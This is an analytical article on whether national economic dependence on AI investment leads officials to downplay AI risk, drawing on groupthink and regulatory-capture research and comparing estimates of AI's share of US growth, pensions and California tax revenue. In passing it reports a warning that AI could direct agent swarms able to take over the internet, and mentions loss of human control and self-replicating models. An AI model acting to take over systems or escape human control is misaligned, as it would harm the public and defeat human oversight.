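# Economic dependence on AI investment and official judgments of AI risk

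## The claim, and how a stake could change official judgment

Governments supervise the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, and many of them also rely on it for growth. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, known as hyperscalers) have spent heavily on data centres, chips and power supply. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites some estimates that this AI capital spending, or capex, accounts for about half of the growth in American output. The spending has also lifted the share prices that household wealth and pensions depend on. An economy's dependence on AI is how much growth, household wealth, pensions or tax receipts would fall if AI investment or AI share prices fell.

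Some observers believe that this dependence distorts official judgment of AI's dangers. They argue that it gives officials a stake in the boom continuing, since officials would lose revenue, reputation or elections in a slump. In their view, this stake changes what officials believe, say or do about AI, and officials neglect the harm the technology might cause because warnings and restrictions could slow investment. Economists and lawyers have made a similar argument about the people who supervised housing and banking before 2008.

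Each step from an economic stake to a changed judgment can fail. An official may care little about share prices, or may care a great deal and conclude that an economy so reliant on one technology should supervise it more strictly.

### Who makes the claim

The simplest version of the claim is about President Donald Trump, who in September 2026 rejected calls from AI executives to slow the technology down. *Pravi razlog zbog kojeg Trump snažno gura razvoj umjetne inteligencije*, an article on Forbes' Bosnian site, presents his position as politically risky less than two months before midterm elections, because voters have become sceptical of data centres near their homes. It suggests that a wider economic interest may explain his resolve, namely what would happen to the American economy if the AI boom stopped suddenly during his term. The article is inferring his motive from his interest,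 and many other motives would produce the same conduct.

Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the companies take the initiative. AI developers need favourable treatment on copyright, energy and building permits, and public hostility makes that treatment harder to sustain. A company in OpenAI's position therefore gains from growing large enough to make politicians wary of ending government support, because they can picture a stock market crash on their watch. Leicht doubts that a bailout would follow. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, most of them in a state that does not decide elections, other users could take over much of the computing capacity, and rescuing an unpopular industry would itself be unpopular. In his view, the company mainly wants to seem too big to fail, and its finance chief weakened that impression by openly mentioning a federal "backstop".

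A column in the Indian newspaper Mint describes a less tangible stake, which is growth that a government hopes for rather than wealth that its voters already hold. Its example is Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister went from wanting his country to be the home of AI safety regulation to wanting no legislation at all. The columnist attributes this and similar shifts elsewhere to an urge to use a technology that could revive stagnant economies. Hoped-for growth may well be the more common stake outside the United States.

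*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by the Open Markets Institute, draws the most direct parallel with housing. The institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that policymakers recognized the housing bubble only when the financial system began to fail, and then rescued the firms responsible. It quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and reads the remark as groundwork for a bailout. The institute worries about public money and financial losses, not runaway machines, and dismisses talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as hype.

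Other writers start from the same exposure and argue for more control, so economic dependence on AI does not determine which position an official will take. Khomyn, in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, observes that savers can hardly avoid investing in AI any more, because their index and pension funds do it for them. Disclosure protects investors who can price a risk and avoid it, but these savers can do neither, so she wants mandatory independent testing of powerful models before release. Yerbol Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, makes a similar case in an opinion piece that The News' *Could a department of AI prevent an ai market crash?* summarises. Because data-centre spending helps support the American economy, he considers a single AI "czar" an inadequate safeguard and proposes a government department with powers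 to audit and fine.

### Market risk, safety risk, and what officials can get wrong

Market risk is the risk that AI earns less than investors expect, so that share prices, credit and investment fall. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* sets out a case in which no AI system malfunctions. Data centres cost more than their sponsors have in spare cash, so private credit funds lend the difference. If businesses find AI less useful than advertised, or run small models on their own computers, the data centres earn too little and the borrowers default. The losses reach the pension funds, insurers and university endowments that supply most of the private credit.

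Safety risk is the risk that AI systems cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The two risks have different causes, and more capable systems improve the investment's prospects but increase some of the dangers. The risks are also connected, because a serious accident could lower share prices. So could a deliberate slowdown for safety, which NDTV's article describes as an acute new risk to investors.

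Much of the argument by analogy with 2008 is weak because the financial collapse was itself the harm in housing, whereas an AI bubble and dangerous AI are separate risks. Evidence that officials fail to see a bubble would be weak evidence that they fail to see dangerous AI, and an official who warns loudly about valuations may say nothing about loss of control.

Official optimism means a lower estimate of risk than the evidence warrants, and it can appear in what officials believe, say or do. These often differ. A minister may be frightened but speak calmly to avoid frightening others, or may give grave speeches but leave the law unchanged. A finance ministry may play down a threat in public while its staff work on it privately. The mechanisms by which a stake could produce optimism differ in whether they affect belief, speech or action, so they would leave different evidence.

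### Denial that spreads through a group

A motivated belief is one that people hold partly because it is comfortable or profitable. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) collects evidence that such beliefs exist. In an experiment by Mayraz, subjects learned whether they would buy or sell at a future price, then predicted that price. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain from a high or low price. Choi and Lou found a similar pattern among fund managers, who traded more boldly after a year of good results but did not become more cautious after a bad one.

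Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, wanted to know when this private weakness becomes collective. His model has a group of people engaged in a joint project, which could be a firm, a bank or a policy. Each decides whether to put effort into it, at a cost, and each person's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others].

Here θ is the value of the project, and 1 − α measures how much each person's fate depends on what the others do. Everyone first sees the same news. The expected value of θ is G if the news is good and a lower value, B, if it is bad. People can accept bad news or explain it away. They then have to wait for the outcome, and hope is more pleasant than dread while they wait, so they have a reason to deny bad news. The drawback of denial is that they work on a project that will not be worth the effort.

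For someone who has accepted the bad news and stopped working, the outcome still depends on how many others carry on. This realist's expected payoff is (1 − α) × (share of the others in denial) × B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 − α is 0.8 and B is −5, meaning that persisting does damage. The realist then expects to lose nothing if nobody else is in denial, 2 if half of the others are, and 4 if all of them are. The truth becomes more painful to face as more people ignore it, so each person's denial encourages denial in others. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

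The result depends on the sign of B. When B is positive, as for a bank making ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, colleagues who persist despite bad news still do some good, which makes the news less severe and gives everyone less reason to deny it. Denial is contagious only if persisting after bad news harms the others.

A stronger condition tells us when a group can settle equally well into realism or into denial. With q as the prior chance of good news, it is

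(1 − q) × (G − B) < (1 − α) × (−B).

With q at 0.9, G at 5 and the earlier values, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so either state of mind sustains itself in a group whose members value hope moderately. If the members' outcomes depended only weakly on one another, with 1 − α at 0.1, the right side would drop to 0.5 and the group would no longer have two possible states of mind.

Several features of the model fit government. In a hierarchy where the leader's errors harm subordinates far more than theirs harm the leader, staff come to share the leader's realism or denial. People who bring bad news after the group has committed itself are ignored, which Bénabou calls the curse of Cassandra. He thinks this explains why organisations do well to protect whistle-blowers in advance. He expects delusion to be most common in ventures that involve new and complex technology and are usually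 profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially where people cannot escape. He lists the state of the economy among the things nobody can escape.

The application to AI has limits. A worse downside does not always deepen denial. When group members' fates depend little on one another, sufficiently bad news makes them "snap out" of it. Worse news can drive a previously realistic group into delusion only when their fates are closely linked or the good outcome had seemed very likely. Denial also requires that members expect to bear the harm themselves. An official whose pension and career depend on the boom has a motive to deny that it is a bubble, but a weaker motive to deny that AI systems are dangerous, unless the danger threatens the official too or would force an end to the boom.

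### Silence, because a warning can cause the fall

An official who judges AI risk accurately may still say nothing about it, because a warning could cause share prices to fall. According to Open Markets Institute, stock markets fell sharply in February 2026 after Citrini Research, a previously obscure firm, published an openly speculative scenario in which AI agents displaced millions of office workers in 2028. Seven months later, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and NDTV's article lists the resulting drama among the things that ended a recovery in semiconductor shares. Attributing a market move to a single cause is always imprecise. But if a little-known research firm can move prices, a central bank governor or finance minister has reason to expect that an official warning would move them further.

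A small calculation shows when dependence would make silence the better choice. It is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the wealth at stake, m the share of it that investors lose when an official warns, and d the share they lose in an accident. Let H be the harm that an accident does outside the markets, put into money. The chance of an accident is p, a warning cuts that chance by a proportion r, and w is the weight that the official gives to losses that come later. The warning costs m·S at once. It saves p·r·w·(d·S + H) in expectation. Dividing both by S, the warning pays if

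p·r·w·(d + H/S) > m.

Suppose that the chance of an accident is 10 per cent, that a warning would cut it by a fifth, and that the official counts later losses at half their size. Then p·r·w is 0.01. Suppose also that an accident would destroy 30 per cent of the wealth at stake (d = 0.3) and a warning would destroy 2 per cent (m = 0.02). If the harm outside the markets (H) is three times the wealth at stake (S), the left side is 0.01 × 3.3 = 0.033. This exceeds 0.02, so the official should speak. Now let the boom double S while H stays the same. H/S falls to 1.5 and the left side to 0.018, so the official does better to keep quiet, even though the official's beliefs about the danger have not changed. The better choice switches from speaking to silence when H/S falls below 1.7.

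If H is zero, S cancels out, and the comparison is 0.003 against 0.02 whatever the size of the market. Financial dependence alone favors neither warning nor silence, because a bigger market raises the cost of a warning and the cost of an accident in the same proportion. It leads to silence only if some of the harm falls on people whose losses aren't reflected in share prices, and the purely financial gain from a warning, p·r·w·d, is smaller than m. If p·r·w reached 0.07, that gain would be 0.021, and no amount of growth in S could make silence the better choice. Khomyn and Orynbayev argue as if this were the case.

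The example holds m, H and p fixed. However, a market inflated by borrowing may react more strongly to bad news, which would strengthen the case for silence, and wider use of AI would probably raise H and p along with S. If shares are already overpriced, a warning only brings forward a fall that would have happened anyway, so the loss it causes is smaller than m suggests. The example also ignores that the official can act without speaking, through confidential instructions to companies or banks, and can lose credibility by staying silent before a disaster. Finally, it assumes that the official estimates p correctly. An official already subject to motivated belief would underestimate p and choose silence more readily.

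### Leaving a known problem alone

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act on a known problem, in the hope that it will pass. Acting would cause visible losses now, and the regulator would be blamed for them. Waiting leaves some chance that growth or a technical fix will make the problem disappear, and if the harm does come, the official may well have left by then. A regulator can have these reasons to delay without being deluded about the problem or afraid of causing panic.

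This is the weight w in the calculation above. If the official who ought to speak, with H at three times S, gives later losses a weight of one quarter instead of one half, the left side falls from 0.033 to about 0.017. That is below the cost of the warning, even though the wealth at stake has not increased. Short terms of office can therefore produce inaction even in an economy with no unusual exposure, though dependence adds to the cost of acting today.

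Banking offers examples of this behaviour, though they do not clearly prove the motive. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) says that the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, let the lender IndyMac backdate capital injections, which made it look sounder than it was and spared it further restrictions from the federal deposit insurer. Bénabou's slides to *Groupthink* quote a 2008 inspector general's audit, which found that a division of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, knew of numerous potential red flags at the investment bank Bear Stearns before it collapsed but took no action to limit the risks. However, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and competed for their business, so its leniency may have come as much from regulatory capture as from hope.

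The timing of harm from AI is uncertain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned on 12 September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could direct swarms of software agents able to take over the internet. An official who believed him would expect the harm during the current term and could not escape blame by holding off on action. The mechanism is strongest for officials who think the danger is real but distant.

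### A shared outlook

Capture occurs when a regulator shifts towards the interests or outlook of the industry it oversees. Traditional theories attribute this to material gain, in which the industry finances the agency, supports the legislators who control it, or offers its staff better-paid jobs. Kwak, a law professor, describes how regulators can also come to see the world as the industry does without any money changing hands, which he calls cultural capture.

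He identifies three channels. People trust those they see as part of their own group. When staff of the new American consumer-finance agency visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive introduced himself to a man he took for a member of the agency's staff. The man, who worked for the bank's regular regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." People also defer to status, even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and the other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. And people find it hard to act against those they meet often. Gary Gensler, then the head of the American derivatives regulator, estimated in 2011 that more than 90 per cent of his agency's 475 meetings over five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

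Kwak expects such influence to matter most where an issue is complicated and the agency has few people to work on it. This largely describes AI, since the companies hold most of the knowledge about their own systems. But a small industry with clever and prestigious people could win officials over in the same way. Economic dependence adds to this influence mainly by raising the industry's status, because an industry that holds up the stock market looks competent.

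It is also unclear which outlook officials would absorb. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the dangers as overblown. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", on the theory that established firms want rules that would hold back newer rivals. A regulator who absorbed the industry's views could therefore end up on either side of the dispute.

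Kwak thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture decided the outcome. The bank regulators of the 1990s and 2000s may have sincerely accepted the argument, backed by famous economists, that free financial markets served the public. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the same work, Kwak (2013) says that the hard part of writing it was telling cultural capture from plain ideology.

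### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Officials who resist AI rules mostly give another reason, competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in Ireland in September 2026, adding that he wanted to keep the American lead. Savage Minds' *Tenants in a Digital Domain* attributes lawmakers' inaction partly to fear of this competition and partly to an ideology, dating from the 1990s, that holds that technological progress inherently benefits society and regulation can only impede it. Lobbying is another possible explanation. The essay *AI regulation is unsafe*, which is hostile to regulation, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. That would apply to any concentrated industry, large or small.

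Officials may also simply be wrong about the risk, and a stake isn't needed to explain that. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book about extinction from superhuman AI, describes frequent encounters, on visits to Washington, with policymakers who think the companies have their AIs under control. These are campaigners' impressions.

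We cannot tell these motives apart from public statements, because politicians appeal to several at once. *“AI减速论”愈演愈烈 特朗普再度驳斥* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports a post in which Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described AI and data centres as the strongest engine of economic development in history, ahead of oil, gold and the internet. Days earlier, he had spoken of winning against China. His statements could be quoted as evidence of economic dependence, rivalry with China or sincere disbelief in the risk.

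Three comparisons are likely to be more informative because the explanations lead to different expectations for each: officials' private views with their public ones, heavily exposed governments with less exposed ones, and the same government before and after its exposure grew.

| Explanation | Private views against public ones | More exposed governments against less exposed | Before and after exposure grew |
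|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, through motivated belief | Equally calm | Calmer where exposure is high | Calmer as exposure grows |
| Dependence, through fear of a warning's effect | More worried in private | Quieter where more wealth is at stake | Quieter as exposure grows |
| Competition with China | Possibly worried, but more afraid of losing | Depends on rivalry, whatever the exposure | Follows news of Chinese progress |
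| Ideology | Equally calm | Depends on who governs | Changes with the government |
| Lobbying | Either | Depends on the industry's access | Follows the industry's political effort |
| Honest error | Equally calm | Depends on expertise | Corrects itself as evidence arrives |

Evidence of private views can come from internal papers, testimony under oath or what people do with their own money. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields. This suggests that the managers believed in what they were selling. A similar comparison could show whether an official believes a risk is low or is just staying silent about it, but not whether that belief is motivated or innocent. Telling those apart requires looking at the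 pattern of officials' mistakes. Honest error should make some officials too alarmed and others too calm, and should shrink as evidence accumulates. Motivated errors tend to favour the economic stake and to persist despite contrary evidence.

The effect of exposure is hard to isolate in the United States, which combines very high exposure with the largest AI companies, the sharpest rivalry with China and the most concentrated lobbying. Evidence from other countries gives the claim mixed support. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, reports that the British government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment instead. It also finds that many developing countries, which have no leading AI companies of their own, put access to computing power and data ahead of independent rules. Those governments have little AI wealth to lose, but fear of exclusion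 from the technology seems to be enough to make them less willing to govern it strictly, so existing dependence cannot be the whole explanation. A country like Australia would make a better test because it has large pension holdings in AI shares and no leading developer to protect in a race.

The timing of official statements offers a little more evidence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, traces those of the G7 group of rich democracies. In 2023 the group agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers that heavily emphasized risks, including self-replicating models. In 2024 it was still concerned with risk, but it also discussed the benefits of AI. Exposure to AI investment grew over the same period, which is consistent with the claim. But AI products also became more useful, and a gradual change of tone fits several rows of the table. An abrupt change at an election would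 point to ideology, while one that followed a fall in share prices would point to dependence.

All three comparisons assume some standard for how worried an official should have been. Kwak argues that even in banking, where the disaster has already happened, a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, and that reasonable people could disagree at the time about much of the deregulation before 2008. The standard is even harder to set for AI because informed people disagree about whether the worst harms are possible at all. The most telling evidence, which would avoid that dispute, would be a record of an official who judged the danger serious, considered saying so, and gave the effect on the market as the reason for keeping quiet.

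## How much growth, markets, pensions and tax receipts depend on AI investment

Economists disagree widely about how much an economy would lose if the AI boom ended, even for the United States. They have put AI's share of American growth in 2025 at 92 per cent, 39 per cent and "basically zero", all from much the same government statistics.

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026. He estimates that the American buildout will average about 3.6 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or telecommunications took in their booms. Analysts disagree about how much of this money adds to American output, and how much of that output the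 country would have had without the buildout.

### From 92 per cent to "basically zero"

In a post on X on 27 September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated how much two categories of investment in the national accounts, information-processing equipment and software, contributed to growth. They made up only 4 per cent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Without them, he calculated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the post.

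A small part of the economy can supply nearly all of its growth because growth depends on the change in spending. A category that makes up 4 per cent of GDP and expands at an annual rate of 37 per cent adds about 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth (0.04 × 37). If spending then stays at that higher level, it adds nothing to growth the following year.

The percentage also depends on how the rest of the economy is doing, and AI looked indispensable in early 2025 partly because everything else was so weak. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.6 per cent in the first half of the year, so Furman's 92 per cent was about 1.5 percentage points. In the third quarter growth reached 4.3 per cent, and the same 1.5 points would have been about a third of it.

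The 39 per cent figure comes from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis published on 12 January. It covers the first nine months of 2025, when growth averaged about 2.5 per cent, so it equals roughly one percentage point of growth. In The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, Rubinton stands by the calculation but says the figure is probably the maximum, because it includes software, computers and research that may have nothing to do with AI. She adds that companies distorted growth early in the year by rushing to import goods before new tariffs, and that the idea that the economy depended on AI took hold then and was hard to dispel.

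Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to economic growth over the whole of 2025. They disagree with the larger estimates mainly about imports.

### What an imported chip does to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending by households, companies and government, add exports, and subtract imports, because other countries produced them. If a company spends $100 on a data centre in the United States and $75 of that goes on imported chips and servers, the accounts show $100 of investment and $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, and does not mean that the imports made Americans poorer.

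The $75 import figure is realistic. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that imports make up 75 per cent of the extra spending on data centres. He puts the share at about 90 per cent for computers, 80 per cent for communications equipment and 10 per cent for construction. He thinks the true overall share could be higher, but it depends on what companies buy. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. At Furman's rates for computers and construction, imports would make up about 63 per cent of that cost, leaving $37 of domestic output in every $100, about 50 per cent more than in the first example.

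The import share is this high even though Nvidia, the leading chip designer, is American. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that Asian companies such as TSMC and Samsung manufacture most AI chips, and that other companies assemble many of the servers outside the United States, with Mexico and Vietnam among the largest suppliers. They calculate that technology investment net of imports added 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. They put this at around 20 per cent of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 per cent.

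Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, made a similar calculation for later quarters in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then deducted net imports of computers and their parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but net imports subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution after imports was 0.73 points, about a third of the 2.1 per cent growth.

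A fivefold jump between two consecutive quarters is a reason not to rely much on either figure. Timing may explain some of it. If a server arrives in December and its owner installs it in January, the import lowers the earlier quarter's figure and the investment raises the later one's, though a matching rise in stocks of unsold or uninstalled goods leaves GDP itself unchanged. Soto and colleagues have to count all software, whether or not it concerns AI, and all power facilities, including those that serve ordinary factories. They leave out communications equipment, which data centres and mobile networks both need. Because the import figures include computers for households, they multiply those figures by the share of capital goods in the combined trade in capital and consumer goods.

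Most private forecasters who look at whole years or half-years estimate that AI contributes little to growth. Economics newsletter writer Joseph Politano attributes 0.2 points of the 2.2 per cent growth in 2025 to AI. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports an estimate of about 0.3 points from the consultancy Capital Economics, which expects roughly the same in 2026. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate of 0.3 points from the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics. The bank Barclays has a higher estimate. Mint reported in November 2025 that Barclays attributed 0.8 points, or half of growth in the first half of that year, to AI even after deducting imports.

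| Estimate by | Period | Imports deducted? | Points of growth | Share of growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | About 1.5 | 92% | Lichtenberg |
| St Louis Fed | First nine months of 2025 | No | About 1.0 | 39% | The Spokesman-Review |
| Barclays | First half of 2025 | Yes | 0.8 | 50% | Mint |
| Bank of Italy economists | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | 0.2 to 0.6 a quarter | 15–20% | Carpinelli and colleagues |
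| Pantheon | First nine months of 2025 | Not stated | 0.3 | 12% | Edwards |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | Not stated | 0.3 | About 14% | CBS News |
| Politano | 2025 | Yes | 0.2 | 9% | The Spokesman-Review |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" | About 0% | The Spokesman-Review |

The low estimates may understate AI's contribution to growth. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may classify some AI servers as supplies used up in production rather than as investment, and may not fully record the profits that American companies earn on hardware made abroad. When they measure what technology industries produce instead of what companies invest, the sector's share of growth in the first half of 2025 rises to about 40 per cent. But that method counts whole industries, most of whose business still has little to do with AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work at the agency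 that compiles the national accounts, acknowledge in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the accounts have no line for AI, so no published figure settles how much it contributes.

Estimates for 2026 are somewhat higher. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics attributes nearly a quarter of recent growth to AI investment, and about a third when he includes spending by people whose shares have risen, according to Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition*. But Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a blog post with data up to the second quarter, still finds that technology imports roughly offset technology investment in most quarters.

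### The claim that AI is a fifth of GDP

Mint puts all American investment in software, data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment at an annual rate of about $1.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. That is around 4.5 per cent of GDP, and part of it is unrelated to AI. CBS News reports, citing Federal Reserve researchers, that spending on data centres, power facilities and other AI equipment accounted for roughly 20 per cent of American GDP over the preceding year. That figure cannot be right, because American GDP is now about $33 trillion and a fifth of it would be more than $6 trillion.

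The categories in the CBS report closely match those of Soto and colleagues, whose chart shows contributions to GDP *growth*. Their text contains no figure of 20 per cent, but a fifth of growth over a year would be in line with the other estimates. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook a share of growth for a share of GDP. If AI supplies a fifth of 2 per cent growth, it contributes 0.4 per cent of GDP, one-fiftieth of the 20 per cent CBS reported.

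Politicians have used the larger growth figures both to argue against regulation and to warn of an economy addicted to AI. An official who believes these figures has a motive to protect the boom even if the figures are wrong, because motivated belief and fearful silence depend on what officials think they have at stake. Correcting the figures would weaken that motive only if officials learned of the correction.

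### What growth would have been without the boom

Deducting imports shows how much of AI spending counts as American production, but not how the economy would have performed without that spending. When Furman published the 92 per cent figure, he reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the loss.

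There are signs that AI is displacing other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, companies spent 22 per cent less on building factories and 13 per cent less on offices. Tariffs and high interest rates caused some of this decline, but some of the land, electricians and borrowed money used for AI would otherwise have gone to other projects.

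His 2026 article tries to answer the question with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's large forecasting model. He compares the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. With the accompanying rise in share prices included, GDP was about 0.6 per cent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

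These are effects on the level of GDP, built up since mid-2024, so Furman's 0.3 per cent is smaller than the 0.3 points *a year* that Capital Economics estimates. They also leave out any productivity gains from AI. In the model, the central bank responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Furman had guessed at this offset a year earlier, and it makes the buildout's contribution to American prosperity look modest. About half of the total effect comes from the stock market.

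### Share prices and household spending

When people's shares rise in value, they spend some of the gain. This wealth effect works in reverse when prices fall, and the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* works through an example. Share prices stand at about 40 times company earnings. Suppose the ratio drops to 30, which is closer to its historical average, entirely because prices fall. That is a loss of a quarter. American households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they lose $10 trillion. A standard estimate is that they spend about 2 cents less for each dollar they lose, so

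$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion,

or about 0.65 per cent of GDP.

The result is sensitive to each input. At 3 cents per dollar, spending would fall by $300 billion, nearly 1 per cent of GDP. But Bivens notes in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, the slides for the same briefing, that AI-related companies account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the market's growth since 2022, and that prices might take more than a year to fall. If only 55 per cent of the $10 trillion disappeared, spending would fall by $110 billion, or about 0.35 per cent of GDP.

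Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects a bigger effect than Bivens, even from a smaller fall in share prices. He estimates that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 per cent to growth this year, and that a 20 per cent fall in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, would turn this into a 0.5 per cent drag, a total hit of 1 per cent. The two calculations are compatible, because Brown includes the loss of the current boost, while Bivens counts only the decline. A 20 per cent fall on $40 trillion is $8 trillion, and if spending falls by 2 cents for each dollar lost, the decline alone cuts spending by $160 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of GDP.

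In Furman's simulation, losing both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI share prices takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. Barclays was more pessimistic in November 2025. It estimated that a 20 to 30 per cent fall in share prices would reduce growth by 1 to 1.5 points over about a year, and that a halt in the growth of AI investment could take off another half-point. Together, these losses would be close to all of 2025's growth.

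Furman's model treats a bust as a boom in reverse, but real busts can also bring defaults, which have no equivalent in a boom. Bivens was somewhat reassured that companies were paying for data centres mostly out of profits, which creates no debt to default on. This is becoming less true, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest spenders' combined capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Barclays expects them and SpaceX to issue $285 billion in bonds this year, up from about $109 billion in 2025.

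Jobs depend much less on AI investment. Completed data centres employ few people, although building them has helped a construction industry that is otherwise shrinking. Higher-income households own most of the shares and do most of the extra spending. American politicians would therefore see the end of the boom first in retirement accounts and in the sales of businesses that serve the well-off, with fewer of the mass redundancies that follow the closure of a car plant.

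### A few companies in many pension funds

Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the total value of American public companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that the seven made up about one-eighth of the market's value in late 2022 and make up about a quarter now.

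A fund that tracks the whole American market therefore holds about $25 of every $100 in these companies. If the seven lost half their value and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about 12 per cent. The share of its money at risk from them has doubled in four years, and the fund did not need to buy more of their shares for this to happen.

A public fund's exposure depends on how much it keeps in shares and where. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, which invests the reserves of the national pension system, aims to hold a quarter of its assets in foreign shares. Even if all of those were American and matched the market, the seven companies would make up only about 6 per cent of the fund (0.25 × 0.25). Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue abroad, keeps around 70 per cent of its assets in shares. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 17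 per cent, but the true figure is lower because the fund also buys shares in Europe and Asia. Both ceilings exclude chipmakers and suppliers elsewhere, whose shares would probably fall at the same time.

The consequences for government differ too. Norway's government bases what it takes from the fund each year on the fund's expected return, so a lasting fall in the fund's value would shrink a regular source of public money. Japan's fund is a reserve that supplements workers' contributions, so a loss would take effect only slowly. CalPERS, which pays the pensions of California's public employees, promises its members fixed benefits. When its investments fall short, the state and its cities have to make up the difference through higher contributions over many years. A California mayor's budget may therefore depend partly on AI share prices, even if the mayor has no say over AI companies.

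### California's income tax

Changes in AI investment affect California faster through taxes. The state's largest source of revenue is personal income tax, which has high rates on high incomes and taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which count as income at their market value on the day the employee receives full ownership.

In a hypothetical example, a California engineer's employer promises her 1,000 shares when the price is $50. If the price is $150 on the day she receives them, her taxable income from them is $150,000 instead of $50,000. At a state tax rate of 10 per cent, California collects $15,000 instead of $5,000. If the price then halves before she receives another 1,000 shares, the state collects only $7,500 on those, even though she has kept her job and her salary. Because California taxes shares this way, its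 revenue follows share prices much more closely than revenue from a sales or property tax would.

The state must also balance its budget every year. If income-tax receipts collapse, the governor has to cut spending, raise taxes or draw on reserves within months, whereas the federal government can borrow. Elsewhere in the country, data centres matter more to public finances than AI shares do. Mint reports that their construction is raising municipal revenues. This gives some towns a stake in local building permits, but very little in how AI models are regulated.

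### The countries that make the hardware

Goldman Sachs subtracts AI-related imports when it estimates how much AI adds to American growth, but those imports are other countries' exports. AI-related products made up 23 per cent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed cited by Axios.

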